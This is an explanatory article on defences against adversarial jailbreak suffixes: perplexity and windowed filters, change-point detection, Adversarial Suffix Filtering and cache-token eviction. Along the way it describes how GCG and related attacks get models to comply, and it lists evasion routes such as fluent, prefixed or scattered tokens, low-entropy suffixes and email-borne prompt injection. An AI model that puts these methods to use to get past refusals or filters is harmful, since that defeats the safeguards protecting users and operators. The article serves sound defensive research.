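# Input filtering and token eviction as defences against jailbreak suffixes, and which attacks they stop

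## What a jailbreak suffix is and where a defence can remove it

Developers train chat models to refuse certain requests, such as for help making a weapon. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to answer a request it was trained to refuse. People wrote the early jailbreaks by hand, often as stories or role-plays. Since 2023, attackers have also used programs to search for them. The best-known type of jailbreak found this way is the adversarial suffix, a string that the attacker appends to a request so that the model complies.

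The suffix is separate from the request, which is complete without it. A well-trained model would refuse the request if it were sent alone, so a defence can try to find the suffix and discard it. Input filters try to do this before the model reads the prompt. Token eviction tries to do it afterwards, by removing the suffix from the memory the model uses while generating its response. How much these defences help depends on the attack, since many jailbreaks contain no extra text to find.

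*SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of jailbreak attacks and defences, defines the attack as follows. The attacker takes a harmful request P that the model would refuse, applies a transformation T, and sends T(P). The attack succeeds if a judge who sees P and the answer finds that the answer fulfils the intent of P. The judge does not see T(P), because T may have changed the wording beyond recognition. In a suffix attack, T only appends a string s, so T(P) = P + s. Deleting s recovers P, which makes this one of the easiest transformations to undo.

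### How a prompt becomes an answer

A language model continues a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. According to Hugging Face's developer guide *Chat templates*, a chat is also one such sequence. A chat template turns the messages into tokens and inserts control tokens that mark who is speaking. For many models, it also adds a few tokens at the end to open the assistant's turn. Without these final tokens, the model may continue the user's message.

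In an attacked prompt, the request therefore always comes first, followed by the suffix, the closing template tokens and the answer. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted closing tokens of this kind into partly written answers. The model's internal state at those tokens showed whether the content was harmful far more clearly than its state at the last word of the answer.

Whether a model refuses depends heavily on how its answer starts. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) tested this on 330 harmful requests. Llama-2-7B-Chat, which has safety training, opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of cases. The base version, which lacks that training, gave harmful answers 68.6% of the time, but only 2.1% of the time when the researchers forced its answers to begin "I apologize, but I cannot". When they instead started the safety-trained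 models' answers with the first few tokens of a harmful one, the rate of harmful completions rose from near zero to over 50%. An attacker who controls the first sentence can therefore often get a harmful answer, at least from models of that generation. Newer training can affect more of the answer. The method in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) suppressed unsafe text at positions 20 to 100 about 2.7 times as strongly as standard preference training did.

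What the model writes first depends on what it draws from the prompt, and it draws on the prompt through attention. At every layer the model computes three vectors for each token: a query, a key and a value. To process token t, it compares the query of t with the key of each token i up to and including t, turns the results into weights, and adds up the values in those proportions:

weight(t, i) = exp(q_t · k_i / √d) / Σ_j exp(q_t · k_j / √d)

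output(t) = Σ_i weight(t, i) · v_i

Here d is the length of the query and key vectors. A layer runs several copies of this calculation in parallel, called attention heads. Within one head the weights sum to one, so any weight on the suffix is unavailable to the request. Attention is also the only component that carries information from one token position to another, as Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) point out in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, so a suffix can affect the answer only through attention.

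The key-value cache stores the keys and values of earlier tokens. A token can attend only to itself and the tokens before it, so its keys and values never change once the model has processed it. Hugging Face's *Caching* explains that the software can therefore keep them for each layer and reuse them. Raschka, who writes tutorials on language models, gives the example of the prompt "Time flies". As the model reads the prompt, it stores a key and a value for each token at every layer. If the next token is "fast", the model processes only that token, compares its query with the stored keys and its own key, and adds its key and value to the cache. The model repeats this step for each further token.

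The request comes before the suffix, so the request's cache entries are the same whether or not a suffix follows. The suffix can influence only the closing template tokens and the answer. Removing the suffix's cache entries after the model has read the whole prompt is a weaker defence than deleting the text beforehand, because the closing tokens have already attended to the suffix and their entries still contain any information drawn from it.

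### GCG and the other families of attack

Most of this research builds on a search method called Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Zou, Wang and colleagues introduced in July 2023 in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. The attacker picks a target opening for the answer, a sentence that agrees to help and restates the request. An automated search then chooses suffix tokens that make this opening likely, using the model's gradients, which indicate how a change in the input would affect the output. The search doesn't optimise for readable text, so the suffixes usually look like gibberish.

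GCG produced 99 of 100 harmful behaviours in Vicuna, an open model. Suffixes found on small open models also worked on commercial ones, in up to 84% of cases for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, 66% for PaLM-2 and 2.1% for Claude. All of these are 2023 models, and the figures are weak evidence about current ones. People can still use small, freely available models to learn how to attack a large closed one, a lesson that Matt Fredrikson, one of the researchers, drew in Carnegie Mellon University's *Researchers Discover New Vulnerability in Large Language Models*.

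Finding a suffix takes a lot of computation. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) puts the original attack at 513,000 model evaluations. But the attacker can reuse a suffix on other requests. Ben-Tov and colleagues optimised more than a thousand suffixes, each for a single request, and tried them on hundreds of others. Most worked on over 2% of those requests, and the strongest worked on 20 to 60%.

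Xu and colleagues sort jailbreaks into seven types by mechanism. Someone building a filter needs a different grouping, by what there is in the input to find:

- Gibberish suffixes are optimised strings that make no sense to a reader. GCG produces them, and so does AmpleGCG, a language model that researchers trained to generate them in bulk.
- Fluent suffixes also come from optimisation, but they read like ordinary text. AdvPrompter, the attack that Ni and Lao (2026), in *AnchorKV*, use in their experiments, trains a second language model to write such prompts.
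- Semantic jailbreaks work through their meaning, as a role-play does. Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, set two conditions: the prompt is fluent, and it contains no compact stretch of tokens whose removal would neutralise it.
- In-context attacks place examples of harmful compliance in the prompt, and the model continues the pattern.
- Encodings put the request into a cipher or a code such as ASCII numbers. Safety training includes little text of this kind, as Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *When Efficiency Meets Safety*, note.
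- Split requests spread the goal over several turns of a conversation. Each message can be harmless, and only the whole conversation reveals the intent.
- Harmful fine-tuning changes the model and leaves the prompt alone. Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, and after six gradient steps its rate of harmful answers had gone from 1.5% to 87.9%.
- Adversarial images attack models that accept pictures. Jain and colleagues observe that this route opened before automated text attacks worked well, because an optimiser can adjust pixel values smoothly and cannot do that with tokens.

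Suffix attacks are not sharply separated from other jailbreaks. For instance, two separate methods are called AutoDAN. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, treat both as ways of adding natural-looking text to a request, while Ma and colleagues describe one of them as evolving whole prompts from handcrafted ones. A filter that looks for an appended string might work well against added text but badly against evolved prompts.

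### Four places to intervene

The earliest option is to block the whole prompt before it reaches the main model. A filter can do this based on a score such as perplexity, which measures how unlikely the text is according to a language model. A defence can also use a guard model, a separate classifier that checks whether the prompt is harmful. The erase-and-check procedure of Kumar and colleagues also blocks whole prompts, although it uses deletion to check them. It makes shortened copies of the prompt, runs a safety filter on each, and blocks the prompt if the filter classifies any version as harmful.

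A defender can instead delete the suspicious part of a prompt and pass the rest to the model. In *Adversarial Suffix Filtering*, Khachaturov and Mullins (2025) split the prompt into sentence-like segments, label each one with a small classifier, and drop those labelled adversarial. Their software also has a warning mode that raises an error when it finds a suspicious segment, so the operator can block or escalate the prompt.

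The remaining options leave the text unchanged and act inside the model. Ben-Tov and colleagues scale down the strongest attention contributions from the user's text to the closing template tokens, because a GCG suffix acts through these contributions. Eviction goes further and removes a token's entries from the key-value cache, so later tokens can no longer attend to it. RobustKV, a 2024 defence that Ni and Lao describe, ranks the prompt's tokens by the attention they receive and evicts the lowest-ranked ones, typically 20%, at every attention head.

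These choices differ in the access they need. Anyone who can run a program on prompts before they reach the model, including a customer who can use the model only through a company's interface, can block a prompt or delete part of it. Damping attention and evicting cache entries require control over the system that runs the model.

These defences also fail differently on harmless prompts. When a blocking filter errs, the user gets no answer but knows it. When a deletion filter errs, it may remove a sentence the user meant to include, and the model then answers a slightly different question. RobustKV and the attention damping of Ben-Tov and colleagues treat every prompt the same way, without deciding whether it is an attack, so they slightly reduce quality across all traffic.

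### Removing the suffix or removing the request

A defence that discards input can remove the suffix, so the model can refuse the bare harmful request, or remove the request itself, so the model has no harmful request to answer. The literature does not always distinguish these two aims.

Suffix removal relies on the refusal training of the model behind the filter. Khachaturov and Mullins acknowledge this, and they left the Vicuna models out of their tests because those models gave harmful replies to 53.5% of the malicious requests with no suffix attached. A perfect suffix filter in front of Vicuna would still have let about half of the requests succeed. Erase-and-check relies instead on a safety filter, which checks the shortened copy of the prompt. The main model can then be fully compliant, provided that the safety filter recognises a harmful request once the suffix is gone.

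A defence that removes the harmful request does not need the model to refuse, because the model can no longer answer what the user asked. RobustKV does this by evicting the tokens that receive the least attention. It assumes that a jailbreak succeeds only if the added text draws attention away from the harmful words, which puts those words among the tokens evicted. Ma and colleagues observed a similar effect with cache compression, which was not designed as a defence. Operators often use it to save memory by keeping only the tokens that receive the most attention. With one such method at its tightest setting, the success rate of GCG against LLaMA-2 fell from 54% to 16%, which the researchers attribute partly to the loss of the request.

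This aim depends on three conditions. The harmful words must be the ones that rank low, which Ni and Lao regard as an empirical regularity that a role-play could break. Harmless prompts must survive losing the same share of tokens. And the request must be removed thoroughly, because the model uses the same words to work out what to do and to recognise that it should refuse. Ni and Lao found that a cache-compression method that passes only a quarter of the tokens to the later layers raised AdvPrompter's success rate against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 29.9% to 63.2%, in a test where the attacker had prepared the prompts with a different model. They attribute this to the method removing enough of the request to stop the refusal while leaving enough for the model to answer. The figures fit that explanation but don't rule out others. They are still reason enough not to assume that dropping tokens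 is safe by default.

Heavy attention on part of the prompt is a reason to damp that part if the goal is to remove the suffix, but a reason to keep it if the goal is to remove the request. If a designer combines the methods without deciding which aim they serve, one could easily undo the other.

### Attack success rate and false positive rate

Researchers judge these defences mainly by two numbers. The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that a judge rates as having produced the harmful answer. The false positive rate is the share of harmless prompts that the defence wrongly flags. Suppose a team sends a model 100 jailbreak prompts and gets 60 harmful answers without a filter and 12 with one. The filter has cut the attack success rate from 60% to 12%. If it also flags 20 of 500 harmless prompts, its false positive rate is 4%. At that rate, a service that receives 100,000 harmless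 prompts a day would wrongly flag 4,000 of them.

Published false positive rates vary widely. Jain and colleagues found that a perplexity filter flagged about one in ten ordinary instructions, a rate they called untenable for a filter that drops whatever it flags. Erase-and-check wrongly flagged 3% of safe prompts when it used Llama 2 as its safety filter and erased up to 20 tokens from the end.

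The attack success rate depends on the unit of counting and on how answers are judged. Khachaturov and Mullins try 20 suffixes on each request and count the request as broken if any of them works. If each try independently had a 10% chance of success, this rule would give a rate of about 88%, while counting each try separately would give 10%. Many early studies counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success. Ma and colleagues found that this produces many false successes when the cache is compressed, since a model that has lost the request may ramble without refusing. They instead used a language model as judge and counted only answers with the top score as successes.

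A defence's measured result also depends on how often the attack succeeds without it. Pratap and colleagues sent 100 single-turn semantic jailbreaks to each of six open models with no defence in place. Four of the models refused every prompt, while Phi-4 complied with 24 and Granite 4.1 with 56. A filter that did nothing would therefore have recorded a 0% attack success rate on any of those four.

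## Scoring a prompt by how surprising its text is

Language models give the gibberish in a GCG suffix a low probability, and the simplest filters rely on this. They turn a model's probabilities for the prompt into a score and flag the prompt if the score crosses a threshold. The scoring model can be the chat model itself or a much smaller one. The score doesn't depend on what the prompt asks for, so a harmful request in ordinary English passes the filter.

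### Perplexity over a whole prompt and over a window

At each position in a text, a language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came measures how surprising that token was. A token with probability 0.5 has a surprise of 0.7, and one with probability 0.001 has a surprise of 6.9. Perplexity is the exponential of the average surprise over all t tokens of a text:

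PPL(x) = exp( −(1/t) · Σ_i log p(x_i | x_1, …, x_{i−1}) )

If the model split its probability equally among 50 tokens at every position, and the next token was always one of them, the perplexity would be 50.

Suppose a harmful request has 20 tokens with an average surprise of 3, which is a perplexity of about 20. An attacker appends a 20-token suffix with an average surprise of 8. Over all 40 tokens, the average is 5.5 and the perplexity is about 245, so a filter with a threshold of 1,000 lets the prompt through. The suffix alone has a perplexity of about 2,981, so a filter that scored the last 20 tokens separately would catch it. If the request had 80 tokens, the overall average would be (80 × 3 + 20 × 8) / 100 = 4, and the perplexity would fall to about 55. An attacker can therefore hide the same suffix from a whole-prompt filter by writing a longer request.

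Windowed perplexity limits this dilution. The filter splits the prompt into windows of w tokens, computes the perplexity of each, and uses the highest as the score. With 20-token windows, the example scores 2,981 however long the request is, provided that a window starts exactly where the suffix does. Usually none does, and a window with ten tokens of request and ten of suffix scores only 245. A suffix is certain to fill a whole window only if it has at least 2w − 1 tokens, so a filter meant for 20-token suffixes needs windows of about ten tokens.

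Short windows can also cause more false positives. An average over few tokens is noisy, and a long prompt has many windows, any of which can trigger the filter. If every harmless window independently had a 0.5% chance of exceeding the threshold, the filter would flag about 5% of harmless prompts with ten windows and 63% of those with 200, which is the number of ten-token windows in a pasted document of 2,000 tokens.

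### The first tests, in 2023

Jain and colleagues tested the whole-prompt filter and the windowed filter, with ten-token windows, on GCG attacks against five small open models. They used the model under attack to score each prompt. They set the threshold at the highest perplexity of any request in AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests in plain English, so the filter passes every AdvBench request that has no suffix and leaves the model to refuse it. The windowed filter caught every GCG prompt on all five models. The whole-prompt filter missed 1% of them on ChatGLM and none on the others. Without a filter, the attacks succeeded 79% of the time on Vicuna and 96% on Guanaco.

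The false positive rate of about one in ten is an average over scoring models whose individual rates varied widely. On ordinary instructions from the AlpacaEval test set, the whole-prompt filter flagged 6.3% on average and the windowed filter 8.9%. The windowed filter flagged 2.5% with ChatGLM as the scoring model and 16% with Guanaco, although the instructions and the rule for setting the threshold were the same. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) points out that perplexities from different language models are not comparable. A team that replaces its scoring model therefore has to set the threshold again.

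Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, used GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to score 1,407 prompts they had generated with GCG against Vicuna-7B. Nearly 90% had a perplexity above 1,000, and every prompt they counted as a real attack scored above 200. One group scored below 18 because its prompts still contained GCG's starting string, a row of 20 exclamation marks. After a few exclamation marks, another is very likely, so text that no person would write can have a very low perplexity. The researchers excluded this group because the exclamation marks don't jailbreak anything.

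They also scored about 175,000 harmless prompts from seven sources. Proper English mostly scored low, but some harmless prompts scored ten times higher than the attacks. Many of these were single words or short phrases, particularly ones with foreign words, mathematics, code, misspellings or unusual symbols. In an example from *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024), also scored with GPT-2, "This film is good" has a perplexity of 137 and "This film is goodd" has one of 1,045. The typo takes the sentence past a threshold of 1,000 because there are so few other words to average it against. The same typo in a long email would hardly change the score.

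A GCG prompt can't be that short, since it contains a complete request and a suffix. Alon and Kamfonas therefore trained a classifier on two numbers, a prompt's perplexity and its length in tokens. They compared it with a plain perplexity threshold using the F2 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged prompts that are attacks) with recall (the share of attacks flagged) and gives more weight to recall. The best threshold, about 1,000, scored 87.2%. The classifier scored 94.2% and caught 355 of the 359 GCG attacks in the test set. Its scores work out to about one false positive among some 26,000 harmless test prompts. But it missed all 23 human-written jailbreaks, which read like ordinary text.

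This is a very good result for such a simple method, but the problem was fairly easy. All the machine-made attacks came from one program with its default settings, so they had similar lengths and similar, high perplexities. The harmless prompts came mainly from question-answering and instruction datasets, which probably contained little long text with a high perplexity, such as pasted lists of serial numbers. A rule based on length and perplexity would likely misclassify such text.

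### Google DeepMind's test on Gemini

A later Google DeepMind paper, *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025), studied instructions hidden in retrieved text, using an assistant that reads a user's email. The attacker sends an email with instructions meant to make the assistant send back the user's passport number when the user asks for a summary. Unlike in a jailbreak, the user is the victim. Filtering is also somewhat easier, because the operator knows which text came from outside and can score it separately, so the user's request doesn't dilute the score.

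The researchers set the threshold so that the filter flagged 1% of harmless emails, then tested three attacks on Gemini 1.5 Flash and Pro. Beam search produces a string of mostly unrelated tokens, and the filter caught 75% of its attacks on Flash and 68.75% on Pro. The other two attacks, Actor Critic and TAP, produce instructions in natural language, and the filter caught none of them on either model.

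Scoring text in windows helped catch the unreadable strings. In a further experiment, 20-token windows caught 81% of the beam-search attacks with no false positives, and about 90% with a 1% false-positive rate. Even so, the filter did worse than the 2023 results on GCG might suggest, probably in part because beam search picks tokens that are fairly probable under the model, which makes its strings less surprising than GCG's.

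On Gemini 2.0, the best attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time, again with a false positive rate of 1%, which Shi and colleagues already consider high. They had not optimised the three attacks against the filter. Two of the attacks produced readable text, and an attacker who can choose a method will choose one of those two.

### Looking for a lasting change

Fluent suffixes pose a similar problem for jailbreak filters, because no window stands out much if every token in the suffix is plausible. A filter can still look for a small change that persists across many tokens. *Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) partly does this by labelling individual tokens using their probability and information from the surrounding text.

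*Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (Alshaalan and Rodrigues, ICML 2026) applies a method from industrial quality control that engineers have used since the 1950s to detect when a process drifts from its normal level. The detector is called CPD Online, or CPD, after "change-point detection".

It measures entropy, which differs slightly from surprise. Surprise depends on the token that came. Entropy depends only on the model's predictions before that token, and is high when many continuations are about equally likely:

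H_t = −Σ_v p(v | x_1, …, x_{t−1}) · log p(v | x_1, …, x_{t−1})

The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary, so entropy is the average surprise expected at that position under the model's own probabilities. The researchers observed that ordinary and harmful requests have entropies similar to those of the system prompt, the operator's fixed instructions that come before the user's message. Optimised suffixes often raise the entropy and keep it high, even when their perplexity is normal.

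The detector works in five steps:

1. It records the entropy at each token of the system prompt and takes the median, μ, as the normal level. For the normal spread, σ, it takes the median distance from μ and multiplies it by 1.4826, which makes σ comparable to a standard deviation. Medians keep a few extreme tokens from distorting the baseline.
2. It standardises the entropy at each token of the user's message: Z_t = (H_t − μ) / σ. A value of 1 means one normal spread above the normal level.
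3. It keeps a running sum that cannot fall below zero: W_t = max(0, W_{t−1} + Z_t − k), starting from W_0 = 0. The constant k, called the slack, is subtracted at every token. The main experiments set it to 0.
4. It raises an alarm at the first token where W_t reaches a threshold h.
5. It estimates that the suffix began just after the last token at which the sum was zero.

Take a message of seven tokens in which the suffix begins at token 4, with a threshold of 4 and no slack:

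| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standardised entropy Z | 0.2 | −0.5 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Running sum W | 0.2 | 0 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 2.1 | 3.1 | 4.1 |

The alarm comes at token 7. The sum was last zero at token 2, so the estimated onset is token 3. That is one token too early, because the harmless 0.1 at token 3 had already raised the sum above zero. With a slack of 0.5, the sum would have stayed at zero through token 3 and the estimate would have been right. But each suffix token would have added only 0.5, and four of them would not have triggered an alarm.

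Real thresholds are much higher. Alshaalan and Rodrigues use 43.9 in the plots on their conference slides. To reach that from zero, a 20-token suffix must average 2.2 spreads above the baseline, while a suffix that raises the entropy by one spread needs 44 tokens. The method is therefore suited to catching long or strongly abnormal attacks, and a short fluent suffix could end before the sum reaches the threshold.

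Long harmless prompts can also be flagged by mistake, because with no slack, random variation can carry the sum far from zero. If the standardised values varied independently around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, the sum would take about 1,900 tokens on average to reach 43.9 by chance. Text that is on average slightly less predictable than the system prompt would get there sooner. A team whose users paste in documents should set the threshold using prompts of that length, and set it again whenever the system prompt changes, because the baseline changes with it. A positive slack would limit the drift, but in the experiments a slack of 0.5 made detection worse, and on both Vicuna models the method then did worse than windowed perplexity.

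CPD adds almost no computation, because the chat model calculates these probabilities anyway as it processes the prompt. But the operator needs access to them, which a customer of a closed model may not have. A perplexity filter can run on a separate small model instead.

### How well CPD detects attacks

The benchmark contains 1,012 attacks for each of six open chat models. Each attack appends an optimised suffix to a harmful request. For each model, 200 attacks come from GCG, 200 from AutoDAN, 312 from AdvPrompter, 100 from BEAST and 200 from AutoDAN-HGA. The AutoDAN used here writes a readable suffix one token at a time. BEAST uses beam search, and AutoDAN-HGA recombines successful text with a genetic algorithm. The benchmark also contains 1,012 harmless prompts, half from a set of questions in several languages and half from a set of general instructions.

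Alshaalan and Rodrigues report AUROC and F1. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen attack gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless prompt, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. F1 is like F2 but weights precision and recall equally. They set the thresholds on four fifths of the data, tested on the remaining fifth, and repeated this five times. For windowed perplexity, they tried windows of 1, 5, 10, 15 and 20 tokens and reported the best one for each model.

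| Model | Whole-prompt perplexity, AUROC | Best window | Best window, F1 / AUROC | CPD, F1 / AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 0.46 | 15 tokens | 0.74 / 0.77 | 0.82 / 0.88 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 0.49 | 10 tokens | 0.74 / 0.78 | 0.80 / 0.87 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.50 | 1 token | 0.77 / 0.85 | 0.77 / 0.82 |
| Vicuna-13B | 0.51 | 10 tokens | 0.77 / 0.84 | 0.80 / 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.51 | 1 token | 0.83 / 0.91 | 0.85 / 0.91 |
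| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.50 | 10 tokens | 0.80 / 0.85 | 0.85 / 0.91 |

The most striking contrast in the table, 0.88 against 0.46 on LLaMA-2-7B, is the least informative. The researchers state that they chose the harmless prompts to have the same perplexity distribution as the AutoDAN, AdvPrompter and BEAST attacks. Perplexity can't separate two groups matched on perplexity, so this selection leads to an AUROC near 0.5.

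On natural traffic the same filter could do better. Suppose that half of a set of fluent attacks have a perplexity above 100, but only a tenth of a service's harmless prompts do. A threshold of 100 would then catch half the attacks with a false positive rate of 10%, which is poor but better than guessing. If the harmless prompts were instead matched to the attacks on perplexity, half of them would also be above 100, so the threshold would flag both groups at the same rate and the filter would look worthless. Matching is a good way to test whether a detector picks up anything beyond perplexity, but it doesn't measure how a perplexity filter would perform on an operator's own traffic. Matching probably also lowers the measured performance of windowed perplexity somewhat, since a prompt with a high overall perplexity tends to contain a high-perplexity window.

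CPD's lead is modest in the fairer comparison, against the best window, and is clearest on the two LLaMA models and Qwen2.5-14B. On Vicuna-7B, the F1 scores are level and the single most surprising token gives the better AUROC. On Vicuna-13B, the lead is 0.03, but CPD's F1 had a standard deviation of 0.11 across the five test rounds.

An F1 of 0.82 is also less impressive than it sounds, because a filter that flags everything scores 0.67 on a benchmark with equal numbers of attacks and harmless prompts (a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1). On LLaMA-2-7B, about 80% of the prompts that CPD flagged were attacks. Together with the F1 score, this implies that CPD caught roughly 85% of the attacks and flagged roughly 22% of the harmless prompts. The best window caught about as many attacks but flagged roughly 42% of the harmless prompts. Both false-positive rates would be too high for a filter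 that blocks whatever it flags, but CPD could still serve as a first stage that takes little compute and decides which prompts a guard model should check.

In a separate, smaller test on LLaMA-2-7B, the researchers raised the perplexity of the harmless prompts in two steps, to about three times that of the fluent attacks, and reset the thresholds each time. CPD's false positive rate fell from 29% to 18%, while the rate for 15-token windows rose from 37% to 99% because the best available threshold flagged nearly everything. CPD apparently works well on surprising harmless text. The benchmark's prompts are unusually surprising, but these results don't support the assumption that CPD would flag far fewer harmless prompts in ordinary use, so an operator would have to measure how often it flags less surprising text.

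Another experiment helps to explain where the improvement comes from. On LLaMA-2-7B, the researchers tried both entropy and surprise, and for each they compared the running sum with a threshold on the single highest token:

| Method | Surprise, F1 | Entropy, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Running sum | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| Highest single token | 0.73 | 0.70 |

The running sum accounts for most of the improvement, and it works better with surprise, the quantity behind perplexity, than with entropy. Alshaalan and Rodrigues kept entropy because it lets them take the baseline from the system prompt. A developer with a good sample of harmless traffic for calibration could reasonably try a running sum of surprise first. Perplexity filters seem weak largely because of how they combine token scores, since an average over the whole prompt dilutes a suffix and a maximum over windows misses a long, mild shift.

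### Results by attack, and on unfamiliar attacks

Curves of the running sum show the results for each attack. The sum rises abruptly after a GCG suffix begins. It climbs more slowly with AutoDAN and AdvPrompter and varies more between prompts, so some of these suffixes will end before they cause an alarm. In one AdvPrompter example, the suffix resembles a link to an image. Its entropy stays above the baseline long enough to trigger CPD, but no 15-token window reaches the threshold for windowed perplexity.

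How well the filter detects attacks that weren't used to set its threshold matters more to an operator. The researchers tested this by holding out each attack method in turn and setting the threshold on the others, using pools of three, four and five methods. CPD's average F1 scores on the held-out methods were 0.49, 0.45 and 0.47, compared with 0.51, 0.47 and 0.48 for the best window.

Much of the drop in F1 from about 0.8 comes from how the score is calculated. Each of these tests uses attacks from only one method alongside the harmless prompts, so false positives count much more heavily. A detector that catches 85% of 200 attacks and flags 22% of 1,012 harmless prompts has an F1 of only 0.57, although it is no worse than before. CPD also lost its lead over windowed perplexity, which is more worrying. But the researchers picked the best window separately for every model and every attack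 left out, which an operator could not do in advance. The AUROC of the two methods also remained similar, so both still ranked most of the unfamiliar attacks above most harmless prompts. With a slack of −0.5, which makes the sum drift upwards and lies outside the standard form of the method, CPD regained a lead of 0.02 to 0.03.

All the attacks in these tests put the suffix at the end of the user's message. Apart from some GCG suffixes that also targeted a guard model, none were aimed at a detector like this one. An attacker who knew about CPD could look for suffixes that keep the entropy low.

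### Where the alarm falls

To delete a suffix rather than block the whole prompt, a filter must also locate where the suffix starts, which CPD was designed to estimate. On LLaMA-2-7B, 79.6% of the prompts that CPD flagged were attacks in which the alarm fell inside the suffix. The other 20.4% were harmless prompts, so CPD never raised an alarm before the suffix began in an attack. Of the prompts that windowed perplexity flagged, 17% to 46% were attacks with alarms only inside the suffix, depending on the window length. Another 13% to 38% were attacks in which one alarm ran from the request into the suffix, or separate alarms fell in both.

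Some of this advantage arises because a running sum takes time to build up, so its alarms come late, and in these prompts a late alarm falls in the suffix. A window that covers the end of the request and the start of the suffix locates the boundary to within a few tokens, but it counts as a less precise alarm. The percentages also describe where the alarms fall, whereas a deletion filter would cut at the estimated onset, which is earlier. In the seven-token example, cutting at the alarm would leave three of the four suffix tokens, while cutting at the estimated onset would remove the whole suffix and one token of the request.

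## Deleting suspicious text before the model reads it

A filter can cut the prompt where CPD estimates that the suffix begins. Adversarial Suffix Filtering uses its own method to choose where to cut, while erase-and-check tries many deletions instead of picking one place to cut.

### Finding the suffix and cutting it out

Perplexity filters and CPD measure how predictable a text is. Khachaturov and Mullins instead trained a classifier on examples of suffixes. Their procedure, Adversarial Suffix Filtering (ASF), first splits the prompt into segments, using a model that doesn't rely on punctuation, which a suffix may lack or use oddly. BERT, a small language model from 2018, then labels each segment separately as adversarial or harmless.

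Before ASF deletes anything or raises a warning, it corrects the segment labels using two rules. It unflags any flagged segment that has an unflagged segment on each side, so 0-1-0 becomes 0-0-0. It also unflags any segment that contains only the word "question" or "answer".

Together, the two models have about 387 million parameters and need 1.7 GB of GPU memory. ASF processes the prompt once and adds no computation to the main model.

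For training, the researchers collected 419,429 different suffixes from GCG, AmpleGCG and AmpleGCG-Plus, a later version of AmpleGCG. They appended each one to a random instruction from Alpaca, a set of 52,000 ordinary instructions, and set aside about 30% of the data for validation and testing. Because they knew where each suffix began, they could label the segments automatically. The classifier's F1 score on the test segments was 98.4%.

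They then tested ASF on real attacks, using harmful requests from AdvBench and a smaller set called MaliciousInstruct, neither of which they had used in training. In the attack success rates below, an attack counts as successful if any of the 20 suffixes tried on a request worked.

| Model | Suffix generator | Without ASF | With ASF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | AmpleGCG | 81.1% | 1.8% |
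| Llama-2-7B-Chat | AmpleGCG-Plus | 93.1% | 4.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | AmpleGCG | 92.1% | 16.9% |
| GPT-4 | AmpleGCG-Plus | 18.4% | 3.9% |

Khachaturov and Mullins report in their abstract a remaining success rate below 4%. That roughly fits three of the four rows, but the rate for GPT-3.5 was 16.9%. GPT-3.5 answered 2.7% of the malicious requests with no suffix attached, so perfect deletion would have left a rate of about 2.7%. Most of the 16.9% therefore came from suffixes that ASF missed or only partly removed.

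ASF removed the whole suffix in 76.4% of cases. In one failure, it deleted most of a suffix but kept the first two words, "involves grammar", which read like a continuation of the request, and GPT-3.5 complied. The researchers attribute this to the model's weak alignment, but ASF's design also contributed. ASF can only keep or delete whole segments, so it depends on the segmentation model to put a boundary exactly where the suffix starts. When a segment contains both the suffix and part of the request, ASF can delete both. In 2.9% of cases, it deleted the entire prompt.

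ASF was effective against attacks that defeat perplexity filters by repeating the request or the suffix. On 50 requests to GPT-3.5, it reduced the success rates of two such attacks from 80% to 18% and from 78% to 16%. The rates with ASF are close to the rate for ordinary suffixes, as expected, because ASF classifies each segment separately.

### Unfamiliar suffixes and harmless text

All the suffixes in these tests came from the AmpleGCG family, which also supplied the training data. The results show that ASF recognises new strings from familiar generators when an attacker attaches them to new requests. The tests didn't cover methods that were absent from training, such as AutoDAN, AdvPrompter and BEAST, which produce fluent suffixes. The CPD experiments held out each attack method in turn, and ASF needs a test like that before anyone relies on it against new attacks.

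Khachaturov and Mullins reasoned that if a language model can learn to write working suffixes, the suffixes must follow a pattern that another model can learn to recognise. This could also be true of fluent suffixes, but a classifier would probably need examples of them, because one trained to separate gibberish from ordinary instructions is unlikely to flag a sentence that reads like an ordinary instruction.

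ASF also assumes that the adversarial text comes last. Every training example had it there, and the 0-1-0 rule restores a flagged segment that has harmless text on both sides. The ASF paper justifies the rule by saying that attacks rarely work in the middle of harmless text. More recent results weaken the assumption about position. *Beyond Suffixes* (Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan, 2026) used GCG to optimise strings that go before the request. Across five small open models, these succeeded 52% of the time on average, compared with 56% for suffixes. *SlotGCG* (Jeong, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) found that adversarial tokens scattered through a prompt can work better than a suffix and get past input filters more often. An operator can switch off the 0-1-0 rule, but would then get more false positives and should retrain the classifier on adversarial text in other positions.

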